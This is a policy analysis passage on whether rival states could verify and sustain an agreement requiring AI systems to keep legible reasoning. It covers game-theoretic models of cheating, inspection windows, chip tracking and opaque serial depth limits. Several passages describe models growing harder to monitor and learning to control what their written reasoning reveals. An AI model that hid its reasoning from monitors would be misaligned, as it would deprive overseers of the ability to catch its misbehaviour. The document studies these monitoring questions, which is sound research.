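Compounding would help a laggard less if it could not sustain its speed after taking the lead. In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, the cheating laggard overtakes the leader but still finishes second. To benefit, it would have to use its lead before the original leader recovered, for instance by attacking or making threats.

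### Why deep agreements are harder to keep

States comply with most of their treaties, and in the 1990s one group of scholars concluded that enforcement had little to do with it. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied that states mostly sign treaties that require only modest changes from what they would have done anyway. They compare this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals and switches to easier music. Because the music is easier, the orchestra makes no more mistakes than before, but this doesn't show that it could play Mahler without rehearsing.

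Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as the size of the change it requires. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to equal cuts. As the cuts get deeper, the immediate gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. A threat to suspend cooperation for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5%, but even a threat to end cooperation permanently can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

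The legibility tax is a reasonable measure of depth, since it is what each state gives up by complying. A legibility agreement is at a disadvantage to a tariff treaty in one respect, because deeper tariff cuts bring more trade while a higher legibility tax doesn't bring more safety. Inspectors learn the same amount from a readable chain of thought whether the best opaque design would be twice as efficient or ten times as efficient. If engineers discovered a better opaque design after the treaty was signed, the temptation to cheat would grow but the benefit of complying would stay the same. A good compliance record from the years when the tax was low would then be weak evidence of future compliance.

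### A test based on the defector's advantage

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove what the chip has computed or refuse to do forbidden work. They suggest that the most stable agreement would be the one that gives the first state to defect the smallest increase in its chance of winning the race.

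In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state and winning the race is worth *U*. Losing is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. If *p* is the chance of a catastrophe in a race and *c* is the first defector's chance of winning if there isn't one, defecting doesn't pay as long as

*U* × (1 − *p*) × *c* < 1

Aarne and Petrie consider *U* = 1.5 and *p* = 10% reasonable. With these values, the agreement is stable if the first defector's chance of winning is below 74%. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement (*U* = 2), the limit falls to 56%.

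With a seven-month lead and tenfold growth, a cheating laggard stays below 74% until the tax reaches about 11. But a value of 1.5 seems low for a state that expects to lose. If each state values the agreement at its own chance of prevailing under it, winning outright is worth 4.8 times as much as the agreement to the laggard, but only 1.3 times as much to the leader. The table shows the largest tax at which cheating isn't worthwhile under that valuation. It also assumes that the agreement removes all danger, that any cheating brings the danger back, and that nobody gets caught.

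| Danger if either state cheats | Largest tax, laggard | Largest tax, leader |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 30 |
| 50% | 2.7 | No limit |

Fear of a catastrophe can deter a leader from cheating, but it deters a laggard much less because the laggard has little to lose. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that most states would rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, and that accounting for this preference could make defection more tempting. Unless the tax is very small, an agreement therefore needs some chance of detection to deter the laggard from cheating.

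Aarne and Petrie use their test to compare two kinds of agreement. In one, the chips enforce the rules. In the other, each state proves that it is complying but remains free to stop. They tentatively prefer the second, because a state that discovers cheating can respond at once, whereas enforced rules might still bind it after its rival had found a way around them. A legibility agreement would give a compliant state less of this protection, because the state would be free to build opaque systems again but would need time to design and train them.

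Legible designs with a low tax also do better on this test. Keeping reasoning in text currently gives a cheater almost no advantage, because *k* is about 1. Requiring sparse networks would give a cheating laggard a 96% chance at the low end of the measured penalty. Aarne and Petrie add that an agreement is more stable if it removes more danger, so sparse networks could still be the better choice, but they would have to make AI very much safer to offset such a large difference.

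### What a lapse could set off

The tax may not stay low. Oscar Delaney has suggested that opaque reasoning will probably win if it becomes more than about three times as efficient as legible reasoning. That threshold is a guess about competition between companies, and it is well below the tenfold advantage that was the median answer in his survey. It happens to be close to the overtaking point for a six-month lead, which is 3.2 at tenfold growth. Companies often lead their rivals by less than six months, so an even smaller tax might break an agreement between them.

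Delaney also warns that coordination could preserve readable reasoning for a while and then collapse. Developers would rush to apply large stocks of compute to designs that had been off limits, and capabilities might jump suddenly. Aarne and Petrie describe a similar danger, which they call a compute overhang. States that stop complying still have all their chips and can immediately redirect them to methods the agreement had banned.

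The jump in effective compute grows with the tax. At tenfold growth a year, effective compute normally rises by a factor of 1.8 in three months. If both states dropped a tax of 10 and took three months to train opaque systems, it would rise by a factor of 18, which normally takes fifteen months. Nobody would have built the intermediate systems, so safety researchers would have little chance to study them.

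The jump would be slower if the agreement had also prevented research on opaque designs, since engineers would first have to get those designs working. But the delay would favour a state that had been cheating, because its designs would be ready while its rival was still running early experiments. Until the rival caught up, the cheater would have the same advantage as if the agreement were still in force.

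The prospect of such a race might discourage states from defecting. Under Aarne and Petrie's formula, an agreement is more stable the more dangerous its collapse would be. They also think an agreement could recover from a violation that gave the cheater only a moderate advantage, though discovering one secret data centre would make everyone wonder whether there were others. Delaney is unsure whether the risk of a sudden jump outweighs the benefit of a few more years of readable reasoning, but leans towards trying to keep reasoning readable.

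## What detection and response would have to achieve

The gains from cheating calculated so far assume that nobody catches the cheater in time. Inspectors could catch the cheater, but detection deters cheating only if it comes early enough for the compliant state to respond, and only if that state would actually respond.

### Gan's game for a pause

Gan, whose model of copying appeared earlier, also builds a game about whether two governments can keep to a pause, in which both stop improving their AI but continue their safety research. The game needs some changes to fit a legibility agreement, which would let both keep building. Gan assumes the game's parameter values and says that no evidence guides the two that describe what a government wants.

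Each state either complies by pausing AI development or secretly continues it. Survival is worth 1 to a state, and full strategic control is worth another 4. If neither state breaks out, each can expect half of that control. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if both comply, 20% if one continues and 40% if both do. Continuing development lowers a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

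| What happens | Payoff to the state in Gan's example |
|---|---|
| Both comply | 0.9 × (1 + 0.5 × 4) − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It cheats and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 0.5 × 4) − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival cheats | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each state does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0 when they could have had 2.5.

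Suppose inspectors would uncover cheating at an average rate of *m* findings a month. A finding counts only if it comes within the response window, *w*, the number of months in which the other state can still act before the cheater's gain is decisive. The chance of that is 1 − e^(−*mw*). If the finding comes in time, the other state restarts its own programme and the cheater gets only the race payoff. Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

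*m* ≥ *ξ* / *w*, where *ξ* = ln[(cheat − race) / (comply − race)]

*ξ* (xi) measures how tempting it is to cheat. In the example it is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383. With a window of 12 months, *m* has to be at least 0.032, which means an average wait of 31 months for a finding. The resulting 32% chance of catching a cheater in time is enough to deter cheating, because the cheater would gain 0.7 if it succeeded and lose 1.5 if it didn't.

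Gan assumes that monitoring costs each state 27 × *m*. Neither state will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so *m* can't exceed 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.056, or about 6.9 months.

In Gan's pause, both states keep adding chips while their AI stands still, so a laggard that starts cheating later needs less time to reach the leader's frozen level. It needs 12 months if it starts cheating immediately, 8.6 if it starts after a year and 5.7 after two years. This window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and after that the two states would no longer pay for enough monitoring.

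That date is much less certain than it looks. Halving the price of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, and doubling the price rules out the agreement from the start. The date also depends on the laggard getting 81% of its initial progress by copying. In the versions of the model that better fit China's share of the world's compute, the laggard copies less and cooperation lasts only until month 8.0 or month 2.5. Even when both conditions hold, two governments that each expect the other to cheat will still race.

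### Adapting the game to legibility

Under a legibility agreement both states go on developing AI, so every development cost can be set to 0.8. A cheater gets the share of control given by the earlier formulas for cheating, instead of all of it. A state that complies or races keeps its ordinary share, which is 79% for the leader and 21% for the laggard with a seven-month lead and tenfold yearly growth. The rest of Gan's numbers can stay the same, though this favors the agreement by assuming that legible design makes AI as safe as a pause would.

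With a tax of 3, a laggard that cheats undetected has a 44% share. Its payoffs are

comply: 0.9 × (1 + 4 × 0.207) − 0.8 = 0.845

cheat: 0.8 × (1 + 4 × 0.439) − 0.8 = 1.405

race: 0.6 × (1 + 4 × 0.207) − 0.8 = 0.297

The chance of timely detection that just deters it is

(cheat − comply) / (cheat − race) = 0.560 / 1.108 = 51%

The costs cancel because every payoff includes the same 0.8. The table repeats the calculation for other taxes and for the leader.

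| Tax *k* | Chance of timely detection needed to deter the laggard | Needed to deter the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9% | 0% |
| 3 | 51% | 0% |
| 10 | 73% | 12% |
| 100 | 80% | 16% |

The leader needs so little monitoring because it already expects to have most of the control. Escaping a tax of 3 would add 13 percentage points to its share but double the danger from 10% to 20%. On these numbers, cheating is worth slightly less to the leader than complying (2.944 against 2.955), so a slightly higher tax would tempt it to cheat.

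The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends heavily on how dangerous a race is assumed to be. If a race were no more dangerous than the agreement, a cheater would lose nothing by being caught, and only certain detection would deter it. With a tax of 3, halving all three of Gan's probabilities raises the required chance of detection to 73% for the laggard and 28% for the leader. The value of control matters just as much. If control is worth 1 instead of 4, a 15% chance of detection is enough to deter the laggard.

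The length of the lead makes little difference. The laggard's figure is 48% whether the lead is four months or ten, so two governments that disagree about the lead could still agree on how much monitoring they need.

Setting all the costs equal assumes that the tax imposes no burden beyond its effect on the rivalry. If legible systems added 0.1 to the cost of complying, the figures for a tax of 3 would rise to 60% for the laggard and 7% for the leader. The calculation also assumes that an equal tax leaves each state's share unchanged, which is the best case for a leader.

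More awkwardly, the 9% and 51% figures assume that the leader goes back to racing once it catches the laggard. But under a tax of 3, a leader that discovers cheating can expect a payoff of 1.79 if it keeps complying and 1.70 if it races, because racing doubles the danger again. It would rather tolerate the cheating, and the laggard may well guess this. The leader prefers to race only if the tax is above about 3.4.

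For lower taxes, the leader would need a milder punishment, such as cutting off the laggard's chip supply, or a way to commit to a response it would later regret. Gan runs into the same difficulty. When the game uses the catastrophe risks from the underlying scenario, in which a race carries an 80% chance of disaster, the leader's threat to restart isn't credible for the first six months of the pause. Some danger in a race helps deter cheating, but too much makes the leader's threat to race hard to believe.

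### How early a finding has to come

In Gan's pause, a state that catches its rival cheating can resume the work it had stopped, but a state that has complied with a legibility requirement has no up-to-date opaque system to return to. It has to choose a design, free up enough chips, and then train, test and deploy the new system. Training alone would take a while. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier development as using thousands of chips over several months. The state's engineers may also have little experience with opaque designs.

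The cheater also needs time to build an opaque system, which gives the compliant state time to respond. Suppose either state needs nine months to build one, and the cheater's advantage becomes decisive once it has been the only state with such a system for six months. If the cheater starts on 1 January, it has the system on 1 October and a decisive advantage on 1 April. The compliant state must start by 1 July to have its own system by then.

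Both states would need nine months to build an opaque system, so the cheater has its system to itself for as long as the other state delays starting its own. The cheater needs six months alone, so the other state has to begin building within six months of the start of cheating, three months before there is a finished opaque system to find. If its government takes a month to confirm that the evidence is sound and decide what to do, inspectors have five months to detect the cheating. They would have less time if the cheater had already worked out its design in small experiments.

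In this example, detecting the system after it is finished would be too late. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that a regime provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a prohibited training run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

Nobody knows how long a state would need to be the only one with an opaque system to gain an advantage from it. If it used the system mainly for research, the advantage might grow slowly at first and then quickly, as in the earlier example of two equal states. If it used the system to attack a rival's computer networks, it might need only weeks.

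With a six-month window, a 51% chance of timely detection requires 0.117 findings a month, or one every eight and a half months on average. A tax of 10 requires 0.217 findings a month, or one in just under five months on average.

The laggard may not want to pay for that. It gains only 0.55 from the agreement, compared with 1.5 in Gan's example, because it has a smaller share of control and saves no development costs. At Gan's price, it would pay for at most 0.020 findings a month. That is enough for a tax of 1.5, which requires 0.016, but for a tax of 3, the price of monitoring would have to fall to just over a sixth of Gan's. Gan's price is invented, so the comparison between taxes is more informative than either result. A higher tax requires more monitoring but gives neither state more reason to pay for it.

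Deterrence of this kind also leaves a lot of risk. A laggard that cheated anyway, through misjudgement or because it valued control more than the model assumes, would get away with it about half the time. To reduce that chance to 10%, inspectors would need to average 0.38 findings a month, or about one every two and a half months.

Gan's shrinking window is less of a worry under a legibility agreement. The window shrinks because chips accumulate while the frontier is frozen, but under a legibility agreement the frontier keeps advancing. The discovery of a better opaque design could make the agreement harder to police over time.

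### Whether inspections endanger the inspected state

Gan counts monitoring as an expense but leaves out what inspectors might learn. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this learning is the main obstacle to agreements, and that the expense is usually trivial. They note that two states that arm against each other could nearly always agree to spend less and keep the same relative position, yet such agreements are rare. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a state could let in enough inspectors to make cheating obvious.

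Coe and Vaynman answer that inspectors looking for cheating also see other things. In their model, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. Monitoring has to be strong enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or outbuild the other than to keep the agreement. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, no agreement is possible, even though both states would prefer one to an arms race. In an appendix, they show that the main results hold when both states can arm.

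The obstacle disappears if spies and satellites alone can reach the minimum, because then nobody needs inspectors. It also disappears if inspections reveal nothing of military use, because some level of inspection will then always support a deal, however tempting it is to cheat and however slowly the other side responds. The nine-month example shows why even a slow response could be enough. If the compliant state discovered the cheating on the first day, both states would start building that day and finish together. Very early detection can make up for a slow response, but it requires the kind of access that a state has most reason to refuse.

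Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the Special Security Office. That office had hidden the weapons programmes, but it also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

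The Washington Naval Treaty did not need inspectors, but between the wars the great powers failed to agree on limits for armies or aircraft. Those limits would have required inspections, since a factory making airliners could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain resisted inspections, partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

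The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can arrange verification without unrestricted inspections. The United States first proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms itself. The two sides settled for narrower access, with a sensor at one production plant that showed only whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes equipment developed for the treaty that distinguished the banned SS-20 from the outwardly identical SS-25 by the neutrons each gave off. AI has no equivalent because, according to the paper, methods for interpreting neural networks don't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

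Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict to be worst when the forbidden activity is small, quick and similar to permitted work, when other secrets are in the same place, and when the inspected state is generally closed. A legibility agreement looks like a hard case on each of these counts. An opaque training run looks much like a legible one from outside. It may share a data centre with commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. China is also a fairly closed state.

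Increasing the tax from 1.5 to 10 raises the chance of detection needed to deter the laggard from 9% to 73%, so the minimum level of monitoring rises too. The maximum safe level depends on what inspectors might see, and a higher tax does not raise it. A large enough tax may therefore prevent two states from safely policing an agreement that they could have policed at a lower tax.

Inspection also depends on what the inspectors are trying to establish. A program could confirm that a model has the required form (that most of its weights are zero, say, or that it doesn't loop) by examining the code and weights and returning yes or no. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes an automated code review that would report only what is relevant to compliance. Inspectors would still have to be sure that the review covered all the code and that the developer couldn't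 fool it.

A check that only confirms a system is readable could give away very little. But legible design was supposed to reassure a rival about what the system would do, and that requires someone to read it. Reading it brings back the danger that an inspector learns how to make a military system fail.

Daley thinks that better technology could make agreement harder. An AI program that can spot a prohibited training run in a data centre's records can also work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. The inspected state also has to consider what future programs might extract from data its rival has stored. It therefore hands over less, its rival becomes more suspicious and asks for more, and the inspected state grows more afraid of exposing its secrets. Daley proposes monitoring that is technically unable to pass on anything except whether the state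 is complying, with a way for that state to check what left the building. Daley admits that it is conjecture whether this would work against a hostile government.

Coe and Vaynman suggest some ways to ease this problem. A neutral body could carry out the inspections and report only whether a state was complying, though both states would have to trust it more than Iraq could trust the UN's inspectors. Better satellites and sensors could reduce the need for access. States that are already more open should find agreement easier, but this helps less when only one of the two is open.

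Other writers doubt that verification is what prevents agreements. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must first be willing, at least in principle, to make a deal. Daley raises a similar doubt about AI, arguing that a leader that expects a lasting and decisive advantage has no reason to join even an agreement that only gives warning. More encouragingly, a War on the Rocks analysis of past agreements finds that states have achieved arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones.

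Governments also decide for themselves how much doubt they will accept. Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a seismologist. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that required inspections.

### What inspectors could check today

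Reviews from the past two years are fairly optimistic about counting chips and much less so about understanding models. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could immediately start visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Most of the other methods they examine need years of research. They also warn that many important properties of a model may remain impossible to verify, even when inspectors are certain they have the right model, because the science of testing models is young.

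Baker and colleagues set out six largely independent ways to check what a data centre is doing. Three depend on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The methods that depend on people could start soon, but it is unclear how well they would work. A determined state could probably get round the equipment until engineers have done much more work on it.

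Baker and colleagues think that inspectors who know which models, data and code a state used could check any rule that can be stated as a measurable property of them. This would work for a limit on nonzero weights or a ban on loops, but less well for a rule that a model's written reasoning must reflect how it reached its answer, because there is no agreed way to measure that.

Engineers are also working on ways to show that a known data centre is running no secret workload. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a coded fingerprint of all data entering or leaving the centre, so that the owner could later show that its declared work accounts for all of that data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the wider field as feasible in principle but "unevenly mature in practice".

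Checking a model in use is harder when the state running it wants to deceive. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI systems after training, including chain-of-thought monitoring. Fifteen build on technology already in commercial use, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself. Such a state might, for example, lie about which model it is using. Keeping reasoning in text currently has the lowest tax of any legible design, but it depends heavily on this weak kind of check.

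Hidden data centres are the biggest gap. New chips are fairly easy to track because one company, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced ones, but existing chips are harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced more than three-quarters of the world's frontier AI chips to their owners, but has identified the buildings for only about 15% of the chips. (Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a government could presumably find more.) Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe cover thousands of chips running for months, and a cheater might need no more than that if the tax is high.

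Scher also considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and says a cheater could do much of its research on very little hardware. Scher cites Barnett's finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to come up with about half the innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No inspector could find every group of eight chips. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a cheater would eventually need a bigger site. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code for all training on declared chips to look for unfamiliar methods. This would keep a new opaque design out of the largest data centres, but not out of a hidden one.

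Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be most effective for detecting hidden sites. An American programme for reporting financial crimes pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties collected, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An engineer who exposed a secret military project would need more than money, and Scher mentions asylum for the informant's family. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues adds short-notice inspections modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, although no state has ever used its right to demand one under that convention.

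Testing the cheater's declared models wouldn't reliably reveal a hidden system either, because researchers can't yet predict a model's abilities well enough to tell a hidden system's help from ordinary progress. So detection would depend mostly on an informant or an intelligence agency learning of the project within its first few months. Nobody can currently say whether the chance of that is closer to 9% or 73%.

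## Terms that could make an agreement acceptable

Negotiators can't control how soon an informant comes forward, but they can choose terms that make cheating less rewarding or spread the tax more evenly. Most of these terms favour one side, and some conflict with each other.

### Matching the instrument to the tax

If the tax is small, two rival states may not need a treaty. Delaney and colleagues compare voluntary commitments by companies, domestic law and international agreements for keeping reasoning readable, and would choose between them by weighing the tax against the benefit to society. In *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, Delaney explains that companies could coordinate among themselves while the tax is low. A government could go further by requiring readable reasoning in every sufficiently advanced model, or by refusing to buy models without it. A treaty might be needed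 if governments feared that research would move abroad or that their own industry would fall behind.

At tenfold yearly growth, that fear would arise quite early. If the United States alone taxed its companies, it would lose about one month of a seven-month lead with a tax of 1.2, two months with a tax of 1.5, and nearly six with a tax of 3. A domestic law therefore favours the state that doesn't pass one, and that state breaks no agreement by leaving its companies untaxed.

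Voluntary disclosure, the lightest instrument, did not do well in 2026. In January the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advised developers to publish standard tests of how clear and faithful their models' reasoning is, and to report the results. In September OpenAI disclosed that its Astra model was substantially harder to monitor than earlier ones, and released it anyway. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, conclude that reputation alone may not be enough to keep reasoning readable. They recommend five regular disclosures, including how much harmful behaviour gets past a developer's monitors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have between them reported all five, but none reports the full set.

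Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard with "thoughtful technical specifications", because other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

Kahn also mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. If that held at the frontier, giving up loops would mean a tax of 2 to 10. This is far above the 0.6 that Schwethelm and colleagues measured for predicting text, but loops seem to help less with that task than with reasoning. Even a tax of 2 amounts to a delay of 3.6 months, which is longer than many companies' lead over their nearest competitor, so companies would probably not keep a voluntary promise to give up loops.

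### Making legible designs cheaper

A lower tax makes cheating less rewarding and easier to deter. Reducing *k* from 3 to 1.5 cuts a cheating laggard's chance of prevailing from 44% to 28%. In the adapted version of Gan's game, the same reduction means a 9% chance of timely detection is enough to deter the laggard, down from 51%. Delaney asks technical researchers to make readable reasoning cheaper to train, and to keep working on ways to interpret a model's internal numbers in case readable reasoning disappears. The two governments could jointly fund both kinds of research.

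China would probably gain more from a joint programme, because it has fewer chips to absorb the tax and more to learn from American researchers. The United States could limit what it gave away by choosing topics that reveal less, such as how to question models about their reasoning rather than how to train frontier models. OpenAI has found that asking models follow-up questions makes them easier to monitor, and this requires no change to a model's design.

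However, *k* is a ratio, so a discovery that helps legible and opaque designs equally doesn't reduce it. Joint research would have to concentrate on problems that only legible designs have, such as how inefficiently sparse networks run on today's chips.

### Compensating the side that loses more

Suppose the tax is 5 for the United States and 3 for China, which in an earlier example cut a seven-month lead to 4.3 months. Before the tax, the United States has 3.83 units of effective compute and China has 1. To restore the seven-month lead, negotiators have to raise the ratio of US to Chinese effective compute by a factor of 5/3, or about 1.67.

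The United States and China could make an agreement acceptable through compute quotas, much as the naval powers fixed the ratio of their battleships in 1922. China could accept a limit of 0.6 units, or the United States could receive a quota of 6.4 units while China stayed at 1. The larger American quota is a concession only if the agreement limits compute, because otherwise the United States could add the chips without China's consent.

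Both quotas restore the seven-month lead but have opposite effects on cheating. The table uses the ratio form of the contest function and assumes that if China cheats, it ignores both its quota and the tax.

| Terms | Lead if both comply | China's chance if both comply | China's chance if it cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 4.3 months | 30% | 57% |
| China limited to 0.6 units | 7 months | 21% | 57% |
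| United States allowed 6.4 units | 7 months | 21% | 44% |

Without compensation, China gains about 26 percentage points by cheating. Compensating the United States by cutting China's quota raises that gain to 36 points, because cheating then lets China escape two limits at once. Raising the American quota instead lowers the gain to 23 points. A leader that wants compensation should therefore ask for more compute for itself rather than less for its rival, provided it has the chips to use the larger quota.

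If China paid the higher tax instead, its lag would grow to 9.7 months, and the United States would have to compensate it. At the nine-to-one ratio of computing power that Parrack gives, handing over about 6% of American AI chips would bring the lag back to seven months. At the AI Futures Project's five-to-one ratio, it would take 10%. These figures assume that both states keep devoting the same shares of their chips to frontier models.

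The United States could also let Chinese companies remotely use chips in data centres on American or neutral territory. China could not move those chips to a hidden site, and the United States could cut off access if it discovered cheating. Losing access would be a milder punishment than a return to racing, so the threat would be more credible. For the same reasons, China would prefer to own the chips. American policy is currently moving away from such an arrangement, as the November rule restricts remote access.

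Each side would have reason to exaggerate its tax. If the United States claimed a tax of 5 when the true figure was 3 for both sides, a quota 1.67 times as large would extend its lead from seven months to 9.7. Only experiments with opaque designs could settle a dispute over the true tax, and the agreement might forbid those experiments.

American companies might also ask for protection against distillation, in which rivals train their own models on the outputs of a company's model. Kahn notes that distillation is harder when part of a model's reasoning is hidden. A company that gave up opaque reasoning would lose this defence if it showed customers the full reasoning text. An agreement could let companies show that text only to inspectors, which would mainly help the leader because it has more worth copying.

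### Limiting the design

An agreement also has to define what counts as legible. For readable reasoning, the best-developed measure is opaque serial depth. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define it as the length of the longest calculation a model can do without passing through a step that people can read. They measure length by counting the simple operations, each on one or two numbers, that must happen one after another. For example, adding eight numbers takes three rounds, because a chip can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. If written words count as readable, the count restarts each time the model writes one.

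Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for an ordinary language model:

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is how many numbers each layer passes on, and *S* is the length of the text in tokens. Both logarithms are rounded up to whole numbers. A model with 60 layers, 8,192 numbers per layer and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Writing more pages of reasoning doesn't change that depth. If the model ran all its layers four times before each word, its depth would be about 20,600. If it took 1,000 reasoning steps in internal numbers instead of text, its depth would be over five million.

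This large gap makes the measure attractive for a treaty. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. A ceiling of 35,000 would therefore probably ban nothing in use today, so complying would sacrifice almost no performance. The ceiling would still rule out long chains of opaque reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth than dense ones, so the ceiling wouldn't discourage a design that developers already choose for its efficiency.

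A depth limit also suits rivals because inspectors could check it without learning much else about a model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have released a program that calculates an upper limit on a model's depth, and inspectors could run something similar on a declared model and see only the result. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret designs report their depth as a multiple of a public model's. Redwood Research says in its September proposal for disclosure by companies that outside evaluators could verify the reported depths by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims. Rival governments would want stronger evidence than interviews, but developers worry about giving even friendly evaluators access. Davies and Bearman quote Anthropic's warning that sharing details of a model's architecture "presents a high risk of inadvertent leaks".

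The negotiators would have to agree on which steps count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count a step if the model first learned to produce ordinary human material there, such as text or code, if its outputs still come only from that vocabulary, and if nobody has retrained it to use them as a code for something else. The choice of definition can greatly change a model's measured depth. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a passage and then revises it several times. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 23,571 if the intermediate drafts count as readable and 608,016 if they don't. Under a ceiling of 35,000, the model would be legal by the first count and at about 17 times the limit by the second.

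The way depth is calculated could also favour one side. Sheffield and colleagues report that two Chinese models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, have much more depth per layer than standard models. They find the reason for Kimi-K3's depth somewhat concerning, but attribute DeepSeek's to a flaw in their definition, which gives full weight to long sequences of very small calculations. A tight ceiling might therefore restrict Chinese designs first, in DeepSeek's case because of that flaw.

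A model can also become harder to monitor without becoming much deeper. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Pachocki as saying in September that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". But *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* reports that without written reasoning, Astra could handle tasks about seven times as long as GPT-4 could. An OpenAI research report, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), finds that models improve at unwritten reasoning simply by getting better at predicting text. It also finds that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, can make the model better at controlling what its written reasoning reveals.

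*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute on 2 December 2026, reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. A depth limit would probably prevent a sudden jump in opaque reasoning but not this gradual decline. It would also miss garbled text and skills that a shallow model learned from a deeper model's outputs. A state that broke the limit only in the laboratory could use those outputs to improve its declared models.

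### Limiting the result

An agreement could instead require that overseers be able to understand a system or catch its misbehaviour, whatever its design. Each state could then use its own interpretability tools. If a state learned to interpret opaque systems reliably, it could build them and avoid the legibility tax.

AI safety researchers debated the two approaches in 2026, mainly as rules for companies. Supporters of a result rule argued that opacity matters chiefly because it lets a system hide misconduct, so a rule should test for that directly. Such a rule would allow opaque reasoning if it proved safe, and would also cover ordinary models that became too hard to monitor just because they grew larger.

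Supporters of a design rule replied that test results come only after a company has paid to train the model and wants to use it, which gives it a strong motive to dispute the test or make a small repair rather than start again. Tests also cover only the misbehaviour somebody thought to look for, while readable reasoning can reveal problems nobody expected. Defenders of the result rule answered that it is easier to stop a design once there is evidence against it. But that evidence might take several generations of models to appear, and by then the company could depend on the design. Some researchers would combine the two rules by limiting design and requiring companies to publish monitoring results, without setting a pass mark.

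Between states, a result rule would favour the side with better tools. Suppose *k* = 3 and American researchers can read opaque systems well enough to pass the test, but Chinese researchers can't. The United States could legally avoid the tax, and its chance of prevailing would be 92%, the same as if it had cheated. China would presumably sign only if the United States shared its tools, and American officials would worry that the tools would also help China build better models.

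A result rule would reduce the reward for cheating if both sides could read opaque systems, because there would be little tax left to escape. Until then, a design rule seems more suitable for rivals. Inspectors can apply it before a state trains the model, which gives the other side more time to respond. A number is also harder to dispute than a judgement about how well somebody understands a system. Under the combined version, both governments would at least find out if a design limit stopped working.

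### Limiting the scope

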